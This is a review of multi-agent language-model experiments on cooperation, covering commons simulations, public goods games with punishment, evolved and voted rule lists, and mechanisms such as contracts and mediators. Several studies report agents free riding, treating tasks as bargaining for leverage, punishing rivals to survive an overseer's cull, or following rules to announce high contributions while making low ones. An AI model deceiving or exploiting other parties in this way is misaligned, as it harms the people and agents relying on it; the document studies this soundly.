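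Gupta and colleagues ran each condition ten times with seven models, stopping when a villager starved, the fish ran out or 50 rounds had passed. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often reached 50 rounds and lasted significantly longer than every other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. In the scarce environment, these three models lasted longer when they started altruistic. The smaller models often lasted longer in the rich environment when they started selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. The choice of model explained about 28 per cent of the variation in survival in the rich environment, and starting beliefs explained about 2 per cent.

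The policies changed with experience. DeepSeek-R1's villagers first proposed that everyone fish at full effort. By round 10 they had lowered the proposed effort to 0.6, and by round 40 they were proposing a common pool to keep poorer villagers alive.

To find out what sustained cooperation, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, information about peers, or both, in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B.

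| What villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voting and information about peers | about 23 (calculated from the other averages) |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Learning from successful peers helped very little by itself, and groups that voted seem to have done better without it. In the Donor Game, reputation could make generosity profitable, so the richest agents were sometimes worth copying. In the lake simulation, the richest villager may be the one that is overfishing, and a vote can restrain everyone at once. But voting didn't help every model. With voting only, GPT-4o's villagers survived 16.7 rounds on average, while the other two models' villagers survived 32.3. Cooperation collapsed faster when Gupta and colleagues removed punishment, but they tried this only with rule-based agents, so it's unclear how much punishment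 contributed among language models.

### Goals supplied by the experimenter

Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments like these reveal little about the norms language models would form on their own. Vallinder and Hughes tell agents to maximise their final units, and those units determine which agents survive. The results follow largely from the payoffs, as formal models of cooperation predict. In real use, a purchasing agent might have instructions only to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so nobody could predict the resulting norms from a table of payoffs. Anagnou and Salge accept that experiments with people also specify payoffs, but we know far more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

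Gupta and colleagues' study only partly avoids this objection. Their prompts contain no instruction for villagers to maximise anything, but they include the warning "When your payoff becomes negative, you die" and a starting belief about how to fish.

The payoffs in the Donor Game make cooperation possible but don't determine whether it develops. Zhu and colleagues show that when a game has no known end and agents can learn how others behaved, universal giving and universal refusal can both be equilibria. Vallinder and Hughes gave all three models the same goal and rules, yet Claude's agents became more generous, GPT-4o's became less so, and Claude's own runs split three to two. The outcome depended on the model and on how the first generation happened to play. Under Anagnou and Salge's definition, a pattern counts as a norm only if similar groups can settle on different patterns.

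Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that selection doesn't need a goal in the prompt either. Their agents never learned how the market paid them and got no feedback, but their behaviour still changed to suit the payment rules. But the experimenters decided which agents survived, and the agents never interacted, so they couldn't form a norm.

We can't infer the models' own tendencies from these replies. GPT-4o's small gifts could reflect self-interest, caution or a poor grasp of how gifts compound. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing explicit payoffs with vaguer instructions, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Their objection matters less to a designer whose deployed agents will have an explicit score to maximise, because the experiment resembles that situation.

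## Language model agents that choose whether to join a group with punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language model agents choose in each round between joining a group whose members can reward and punish each other and joining one whose members can't. They copied the design from an experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006).

Gürerk and colleagues had 84 people play in populations of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, players first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. They then played a public goods game within their group, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Afterwards, everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

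In the first round, only 37 per cent of players chose the sanctioning group, and they earned less than the others (39.2 tokens against 44.3). Members punished low contributors, who tended to contribute more afterwards. After the fifth round the sanctioning group was earning more, and players moved into it. By the last round, 93 per cent of players were in the group. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who stayed outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

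Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European labs. Five of them met all three criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the group's members didn't earn significantly more than outsiders. In every lab, more than half the players chose the sanctioning group from the start, so the early reluctance to join was less robust than the later move into the sanctioning group.

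### What the models did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested each model separately, with seven agents running the same model for 15 rounds. Agents see their own last five rounds and what the others did, but the program reshuffles the others' labels every round, so an agent can't build a reputation or retaliate against a particular rival. The human players couldn't recognise each other from round to round either.

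In the table, a decision is free riding if the agent contributed five tokens or fewer. o1 and o3 are OpenAI's early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Low, medium and high are settings for how much o3-mini reasons.

| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
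| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | near 0 (last rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
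| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but people took longer to join the sanctioning group. The share of people in that group rose from 37 per cent to 92.9 per cent over 30 rounds. Llama's agents chose it 99.6 per cent of the time across all 15 rounds, turning it down about twice in 525 choices, so they hardly needed to learn that sanctions were worth having. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group as the game went on and ended with contributions of zero.

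Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became more cooperative over time, and o1-mini became less so. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about ten tokens whatever happened. At its high setting, o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview. Each pattern except the first is based on one or two models.

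The agents gave a written reason with every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the reasons into 15 types. When choosing a group, cooperative and defecting agents were equally likely to mention maximising their payoff (about 94 per cent of the time), but they differed on how to do it. When deciding what to contribute, cooperative agents cited fostering cooperation 92 per cent of the time and defecting agents 28 per cent. Defecting agents justified free riding in 28 per cent of these decisions, and cooperative agents almost never did. Defecting agents were also much more likely to call a choice of group simpler or safer. One Llama agent wrote that a full contribution "might influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments". An o1-mini agent in the group without punishment noted that it had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and contributed nothing. The reasons the agents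 wrote may not be what produced their choices.

### What rewards cost and what they can deter

A reward token moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four tokens in total. If all seven agents contribute everything, they average 52 tokens each no matter how much they reward each other, but each punishment token lowers that average.

This explains why GPT-4o earned the most in the table even though its agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama's. Without punishment, average earnings are 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. GPT-4o's agents earned within 0.2 tokens of that figure. Llama's fell 4.4 short, which implies that they spent an average of about one token each per round on punishment. The agents they punished had all contributed more than five tokens. With 0.06 punishments per reward, Llama's agents would also have spent about 18 of their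 20 tokens on rewards. Agents running on o3-mini at its high setting fell 10.6 short and finished below the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Rewards can deter free riding if agents withhold them from free riders. Suppose all seven agents contribute 20 tokens and each gives three reward tokens to every other full contributor. Each agent then spends 18 tokens on rewards and receives 18. An agent that stops contributing saves 15.4 tokens but loses 18 in rewards, so it does better to contribute. Llama's agents may have spent enough on rewards to produce this effect, if they gave them to high contributors.

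Rewards, like punishments, are vulnerable to second-order free riding. An agent that contributes but gives no rewards keeps its 18 tokens, still receives 18, and earns 70. The others can see that some agent gave nothing, but by the next round they can't tell which one. If they stop giving rewards too, the reason to contribute disappears.

A free rider that withholds its tokens whatever rewards it misses is harder to deal with. Alone among six contributors, it earns 67.4 tokens while they average 47.4. The contributors can't lower its earnings any further by refusing to reward it, and it has no reason to leave for the other group, where it would earn 40 by itself. If each contributor spends two tokens punishing it, its earnings drop to 31.4 and it would do better to leave. The six who remain then earn 52 each, so each loses two tokens once and gains 4.6 in every later round. Punishment can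 therefore benefit the contributors here even if it never reforms anybody, but a group that has given up punishing altogether can't drive a free rider out this way.

Nobody knows whether Llama's or GPT-4o's agents would punish a free rider, because they never encountered one. Each group contained only copies of the same model, and the four cooperative models never chose to free ride. The human groups had many low contributors at the start, which may be why people punished more than they rewarded. Some o1-mini agents did free ride, but mostly in the group without sanctions, where no one could punish them.

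In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) mixed models in a ten-round public goods game without sanctions. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents started out cooperating 95 per cent of the time and the o1 agents 20 per cent. The group's cooperation rate ended below 50 per cent, and the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents. GPT-4o's cooperation therefore doesn't last among free riders without sanctions. It is unclear whether GPT-4o would use punishment to defend itself. In separate one-off tests, it punished an agent in 98 cases out of 100 when the agent had wronged somebody else, but in only 13 when GPT-4o was the victim.

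### Whether reasoning undermines cooperation

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation where traditional models succeed. Li and Shirado offer independent support. They tested four pairs of models, and each model played a one-round public goods game 100 times. GPT-4o contributed 96 times, while the reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, while its "Thinking" version contributed twice. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times without extended thinking and 93 times with it, so a model can reason and still cooperate. DeepSeek-V3, a traditional model that never free-rode in the game with sanctions, contributed only 23 times in the one-round game.

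The cleanest comparison in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results is between the three o3-mini settings, which use the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Contributions rose with reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which doesn't fit well with the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. But the last figure comes from a single run in which most decisions were either very generous or very selfish, so it isn't strong evidence that reasoning increases cooperation. The traditional models also reasoned, since the prompt for choosing a group instructed every agent to "reason deeply about the best strategy" and to give its reasons before its choice.

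Most models had only five runs, and o1-preview (about $55 a run) and o3-mini on its high setting had one each. The seven agents in a run respond to each other, so they don't count as seven separate observations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the multiplier, the strength of punishment, the endowment and the wording. They ran each variation once, with only Llama and o1-mini, and Llama always contributed far more. The gap between the two models is too large and consistent to be luck, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the models can differ in many other ways.

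The lack of a stated goal is a bigger problem, because the prompts still ask for the best strategy and show the agent its cumulative payoff, and the sample history includes its rank. A model could reasonably conclude that it should earn as much as possible. Free riding by o1-mini might then show that it is good at inferring the goal a test implies, and a sentence asking agents to look after the group might change the result. The same doubt applies to Li and Shirado's work. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent when they had it break the decision into 15 steps before choosing. But in one trial the last step GPT-4o wrote was to "ensure self-interest", so the extra steps may have given it a goal as well as more thought.

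Joining the sanctioning group may also be weaker evidence that an agent favors enforcement than it seems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the group's members receive 20 extra tokens, although o1-mini's earnings make sense only if every agent got them. If agents also understood from the prompts that joining brought extra tokens, some may have joined to get them.

Models may also recognise the game. The standard prompt calls it a public goods game, and a model trained on economics textbooks has seen both the theoretical answer (contribute nothing) and the experimental one (people contribute, and sanctions help). When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project instead, o1-mini's free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent. They consider the result robust because o1-mini still cooperated much less than Llama, but the drop is large for a change in framing,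 though it comes from a single run and may not be reliable.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether models were recalling well-known results by changing the payoffs of familiar games so that the usual behaviour no longer earned the most points. In one game, an agent decides whether to accept a share of 100 points, and the altered rules give it 40 points if it refuses, so it should refuse anything below 40. Of 12 open models, only one set its threshold correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason. This suggests that reasoning helps a model respond to the payoffs in front of it. That ability will look like selfishness when free riding earns more, but it should help when the rules make cooperation more rewarding.

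### Evidence from newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated their study, in which agents choose between two groups, on models from 2026. Reasoning had less effect on cooperation in studies of simpler games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time with or without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's reasoning ability did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models defect in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason.

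Reasoning models do cooperate when they can tell partners apart. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled labels every round, which prevented such selective cooperation and may have disadvantaged the models most inclined to calculate. Most deployed agents, by contrast, would probably keep an account name or another lasting identity.

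Some uncooperative behaviour has nothing to do with payoffs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied a task in which agents lose nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini still withheld help, and their private reasoning often mentioned leverage and bargaining positions, though the task had no market. This looks more like a habit of treating every encounter as a negotiation than the result of a correct calculation. Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed over long histories even with reasoning off.

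Results on punishment itself conflict. It didn't help the Qwen models that Teo tested. These models tended to punish high contributors, often from the first round, before anyone had a grievance. Teo regards this as a secondary observation that needs replication. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), the option to punish raised final contributions in every run of a public goods game. Agents punished early and then kept contributing without further punishment.

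Perrault and Wilder (2026, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*) caution that changes in framing can dramatically alter how cooperative today's frontier models are, so results from one setting may predict little about another. They suggest varying one incentive at a time, such as whether a partner will ever learn what the agent did, to find out why agents cooperate. In Llama's groups, that would mean hiding contributions from the other members. Agents that contribute to earn rewards should then stop, while agents that care about the group's total should continue.

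## Written rules found by evolutionary search

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no rules of conduct, but a designer can also write a list of rules and give it to every agent. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to write such lists, which they call constitutions. The rules are in plain language, ranked by priority, and included in every agent's prompt. The search keeps the constitutions that raise the whole group's score, so a rule that benefits one agent at the others' expense has no advantage. In the Donor Game, by contrast, selection favoured strategies that made individual agents rich.

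### How the search works

The search starts with a list of rules that tells agents to sabotage their opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. At each step, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reads an existing list and its results and proposes an improved version. Six agents run by the same model then play the game twice under the new list, and their average score determines whether the list is kept. Three populations of ten lists develop separately, which makes them less likely to all get stuck on the same bad idea. The search runs for 30 steps, and every five steps it copies the best lists in each population into the next one.

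The agents live on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three of them need 150 wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can do one thing per turn, such as move, gather, deposit, send a message, attack or steal. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can also protect itself by harming a rival. The score for a run is

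score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. Productivity is the average share of the two projects that the agents complete, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict measures how often agents attack or steal. Because the Overseer removes four of the six agents, survival can't exceed a third and the score can't exceed 0.6.

| Rules given to the agents | Score | Projects completed | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
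|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved list has seven rules. The highest-ranked begins "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Under another, agents should announce a find only if the square holds at least two units they need. The lowest-ranked is "Do NOT use ATTACK or STEAL unless directly attacked in the same turn", with the stated reason that avoiding conflict "protects score".

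Kumar and colleagues think these rules work because they are specific. An agent told to be helpful has to decide whether that means gathering, sharing or talking. Many agents announced their plans while still holding wood they could have deposited, and each message took a turn. But cutting messages explains only part of the gain. Five steps before finding the winning list, the search found another under which agents completed 83 per cent of the projects while still spending a quarter of their actions on messages and gifts.

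The game is a weak test of cooperation. An agent that deposits as much as it can helps its team and also protects itself from the Overseer, so agents have little reason to free ride. The "helpful, harmless, honest" rules eliminated conflict as completely as the evolved rules did. The evolved rules did better only because they included instructions for working more efficiently.

The comparison with Claude is also uneven. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print omits the scoring formula and describes the game as having no explicit winner. Claude wrote its rules in one attempt, while the search could use results from about 180 simulations. The search prompt also included questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether their ranking was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. The winning list is strongest in these areas, so the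 prompt may explain part of its advantage.

Kumar and colleagues tested the winning list in the same environment they had used to find it, and two of its ten test runs came from the search. Its average score fell only from 0.577 in the search to 0.556 overall, so a lucky result during the search isn't a serious concern. A bigger problem is that the game as described can't produce the reported productivity of 91 per cent. If agents gather one unit per turn and the Overseer removes them on schedule, they have 180 turns between them and can gather at most 180 of the 300 units they need, or 60 per cent. The actual game must therefore have differed from the description.

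### Rules that agents vote on

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with rules that agents made for themselves. Agents in the voting condition started with no rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group voted without debate, adopting those that won a majority. The table shows average scores over ten runs, again with six GPT-OSS-120B agents and an Overseer. The grid world and trading averages for groups without evolved rules come from individual run results.

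| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The differences in trading could easily be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no fixed rule suits bargaining between agents whose needs are private. In the grid world, the evolved list has the same seven rule names as the earlier one and very similar wording, so the researchers probably carried it over. If so, the result is a modest test of whether the rules transfer, because this version of the grid world lasted 80 turns and let agents send a message without giving up an action.

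In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens a round and the multiplier is 1.5. An agent can spend a token to remove three from another, and the Overseer removes the poorest agent every ten rounds. The evolved list requires agents to contribute all ten tokens, to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less in the previous round, and to announce that they will contribute fully. With six agents, withholding everything gains an agent 7.5 tokens, while punishment by the other five removes 15. Even with three agents left, the penalty of 6 exceeds the gain of 5. The punishment rule therefore satisfies the deterrence condition as long as agents follow it.

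Nothing forced the agents to follow these rules, but they nearly always contributed in full. In simulated markets, however, an unenforced written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, according to *A Society of Researchers* (2026).

The agents that voted wrote rules closer to government policy. One group required everyone to contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth and stated that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but the simulation had no way to do this. Of the 30 sets of voted rules across the three games, 29 included penalties that nothing enforced, and none required agents to pay to punish each other.

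### Whether agents are reluctant to punish

Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members and that this explains much of the difference in scores. But only ten of the 30 voting runs used the public goods game, the only one of the three games with an explicit punishment action. The prompt for the evolutionary search listed that action and its cost. The printed prompt for proposing rules doesn't mention it, though the summary of results that the program inserts might. The agents also wrote penalties into nearly every set of rules, so they don't seem reluctant to sanction. They may have expected someone else to enforce the rules, as most people preferred in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment.

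Agents also appear to have punished each other without being told to. Niranjani and colleagues report a punishment rate of zero in every public goods run, but their scores imply otherwise. They also ran the game with a multiplier of 1, where contributions move tokens between agents without changing the total, so the group can lose wealth only through punishment. The reported losses correspond to about 58 punishment tokens per run without rules, 11 with voted rules and almost none with evolved rules. Agents may have done some of this to push rivals below them in the Overseer's ranking.

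It is also unclear whether the evolved punishment rule had any effect. Agents hardly ever used it, either because the threat was enough or because they would have obeyed the instruction to contribute anyway. Running the game with only that rule removed would help distinguish these explanations, but Niranjani and colleagues didn't try it.

People are also slow to authorise punishment. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) let groups in a public goods game vote on whom their members could punish. Most groups were reluctant to allow any punishment at first but gradually moved towards allowing it for low contributors, and groups that allowed only this reached very high levels of cooperation. No group allowed the punishment of high contributors in any of the 160 votes. Niranjani and colleagues' agents had only four votes per game, which may have been too few for a similar change.

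### When incentives change after the rules are fixed

The search that produced the evolved rules always used a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then applied the same rules with lower multipliers, while the voting agents made new rules in each game.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

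When contributions are multiplied by 0.75, the group loses a quarter of every token contributed, so it does best if nobody contributes. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't. Agents earned 7.5 tokens a round instead of the 10 they could have kept, and the evolved rules, which had previously performed best, performed worst.

The evolved rules' productivity score barely changes down the table, even though agents' income halves. Niranjani and colleagues' main text describes productivity as use of the pool, but the numbers fit the definition in their appendix, which divides agents' average wealth by what full contribution would have earned. Full contribution therefore always scores about 0.475, however little it produces, so scores can be compared across a row but not down a column.

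Niranjani and colleagues' scores imply that agents with voted rules contributed about 3.5 of their ten tokens on average at multipliers of both 1.5 and 0.75. This suggests that the voted rules did less damage when contributing became wasteful because they had never made agents contribute much. They did better than no rules at 0.75 because agents punished each other less. Niranjani and colleagues instead conclude that voted rules adapt to incentives because the agents can see the multiplier.

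The researchers propose evolving a first set of rules and then letting agents amend it, but they didn't test this. A designer could also run the search across a range of multipliers. A list of rules that scored well on all of them would probably need a condition such as "contribute only if the pool grows", which a search at a multiplier of 1.5 wouldn't select for.

### Votes that software enforces

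Rules that agents vote on may work better when they are enforced. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery and propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approves the law, the software applies it every round. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models.

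When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them, but the increase was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent. Agents often proposed expelling members to reduce demand, but passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named who would be expelled.

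Rehm then held a law fixed and varied when it took effect. The law passed 8.3 per cent of the time when it would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, and 54.7 per cent of the time when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so a failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the difference. A designer who lets agents vote on sanctions can therefore strongly influence the result through the design of the ballot.

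Votes can also help when they are not binding. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader whose policy guided the harvest from a shared resource, though each agent still chose its own catch. Elected leadership raised welfare by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent. Non-binding votes on norms also helped most of the models on which Gupta and colleagues tested them.

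Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found that a policy raised cooperation among human participants more when they had chosen it democratically than when the experimenters imposed it. Niranjani and colleagues' comparison can't show whether voting has the same effect on language models, because its voted and evolved rules differ in content. A better test would give two groups the same rules but let only one group vote for them first.

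### Cooperators and free riders evolving against each other

In the experiments above, every agent in a group had the same rules. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three cooperators one list of rules and three free riders another. In each of 30 generations, the search revised the cooperators' list against the free riders' current one, then revised the free riders' list against the cooperators'. The cooperators' starting rules already included punishing free riders, so the search didn't have to discover punishment. The free riders' rules were to contribute at most 15 per cent and to announce high contributions while making low ones.

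The cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. Three more runs with multipliers between 1.2 and 3 gave similar results. Kumar, Singh and colleagues explain that the free riders learned to contribute enough to escape punishment, while the cooperators learned that they had to punish to keep contributions high.

A simpler possible explanation is that the search turned the free riders into cooperators because the scoring formula rewarded contributing. The formula measures productivity as use of the pool, so free riders score points for contributing no matter how much they earn from it. It deducts points for free riding within a side but none for tokens lost to punishment. Nobody can die, so survival always adds 0.3, and both sides can reach the maximum of 0.8 by contributing everything, whatever the multiplier.

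The result was very different when the search rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score. The cooperators averaged 0.198 across the 21 generations that produced valid results (the other nine were invalid because of faulty code). Since survival automatically adds 0.3, a score this low means that the cooperators were free riding on each other at least half the time. But little of the damage came from the search, because the cooperators scored 0.178 in the first generation, when their opponents were following rules close to the researchers' own, which were never to contribute and to punish only cooperators.

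Kumar, Singh and colleagues also used the search to attack the seven evolved grid-world rules, on a larger grid without an Overseer. Over 30 generations, the attackers never overtook the cooperators and trailed them by an average of 0.27. This is weak evidence that the rules are robust, because the search found only weak attackers. A 20-line program that walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks it killed every cooperator by turn 8.

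Changing the environment made attacks less rewarding. When the researchers cut the success rate of a lone attack from 25 to 5 per cent and raised that of a joint attack to 60 per cent, the attackers' average deficit grew to 0.66. But the cooperators don't seem to have gained. Their scores in the generations the paper lists were slightly lower than before, so the gap grew because the attackers did worse.

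Each of these two-sided contests was run only once, and the search usually judged each list on only two games. The three studies of evolved rules also all used GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models outperform. Because the same model wrote and followed the rules, it may have settled on wording that it happens to interpret well. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) compared seven ways of organising agents, modelled on historical political institutions, and found that their ranking changed with the model and the task. A company whose agents deal with agents built on other models would need to test its rules on those models too.

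## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

In the studies of written rules, the designer chose every agent's instructions. Agents on an open platform may run on different models and serve users with conflicting goals, so the platform's designer may control only the rules of their interaction. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of changing those rules: repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts. They tested each with six language models playing four social dilemmas against each other. Under all four, agents could still act as they would in the original game, and nobody added points from outside.

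### How each mechanism changes a prisoner's dilemma

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, an agent earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

Repetition gives agents something to lose. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that defects gains 1 point immediately, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 point in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting brings no gain if

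δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

This holds when δ is at least one half. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, so a defector could expect to lose 4 points for the 1 it gained. General results of this kind, called folk theorems, show that if the game is likely enough to continue, agents can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single round.

Under reputation, agents get a new partner each round and see a record of the partner's recent behaviour. The same arithmetic applies if new partners treat a defector as its old partner would have. Tewolde and colleagues tested two kinds of record. The simple one lists what the partner did and what its previous partners did to it. The fuller one also lists what those partners had done in earlier rounds, which can show whether a defection was justified punishment.

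A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates when both agents delegate and defects when only one does. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating independently. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. This would not hold if the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, because the partner could then defect independently and get 3.

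A contract transfers points between agents depending on what they do. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector gives its partner 2 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, contract signed | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, contract signed | 1 | 1 |

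Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Unlike costly punishment, the contract doesn't destroy any points.

### A theorem with a gap in it

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in a very wide class of games. If every player would prefer some combination of actions to an equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players those better payoffs without relying on threats they would not want to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. For reputation, the proof also needs the fuller records and an unlimited history. With simple or shortened records, the result still holds, but only if equilibria are allowed to rely on empty threats.

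The theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, and universal defection remains one under all four mechanisms. An agent whose partners always defect does best to defect too, however long the game lasts. Delegating brings no benefit if nobody else delegates, and signing a contract has no effect if another player refuses to sign. Theory alone can't predict whether a group of language models will reach the good equilibrium or stay in the bad one.

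### What the models achieved

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played three other games:

- A public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- A traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
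- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest in another's business while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and left out the names of the games. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 per cent is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the average when everyone cooperates. The figures below for single games are calculated from average payoffs.

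| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, simple records | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

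Most of the lead that contracts have over mediators comes from the public goods game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the two perform almost equally well. This is likely because a mediator in a three-player game may cooperate only when all three players delegate to it, so a single agent that doesn't delegate can end cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate. Under a good contract, each signer does best by cooperating whatever the others do, so the main loss from an erratic agent is its own contribution.

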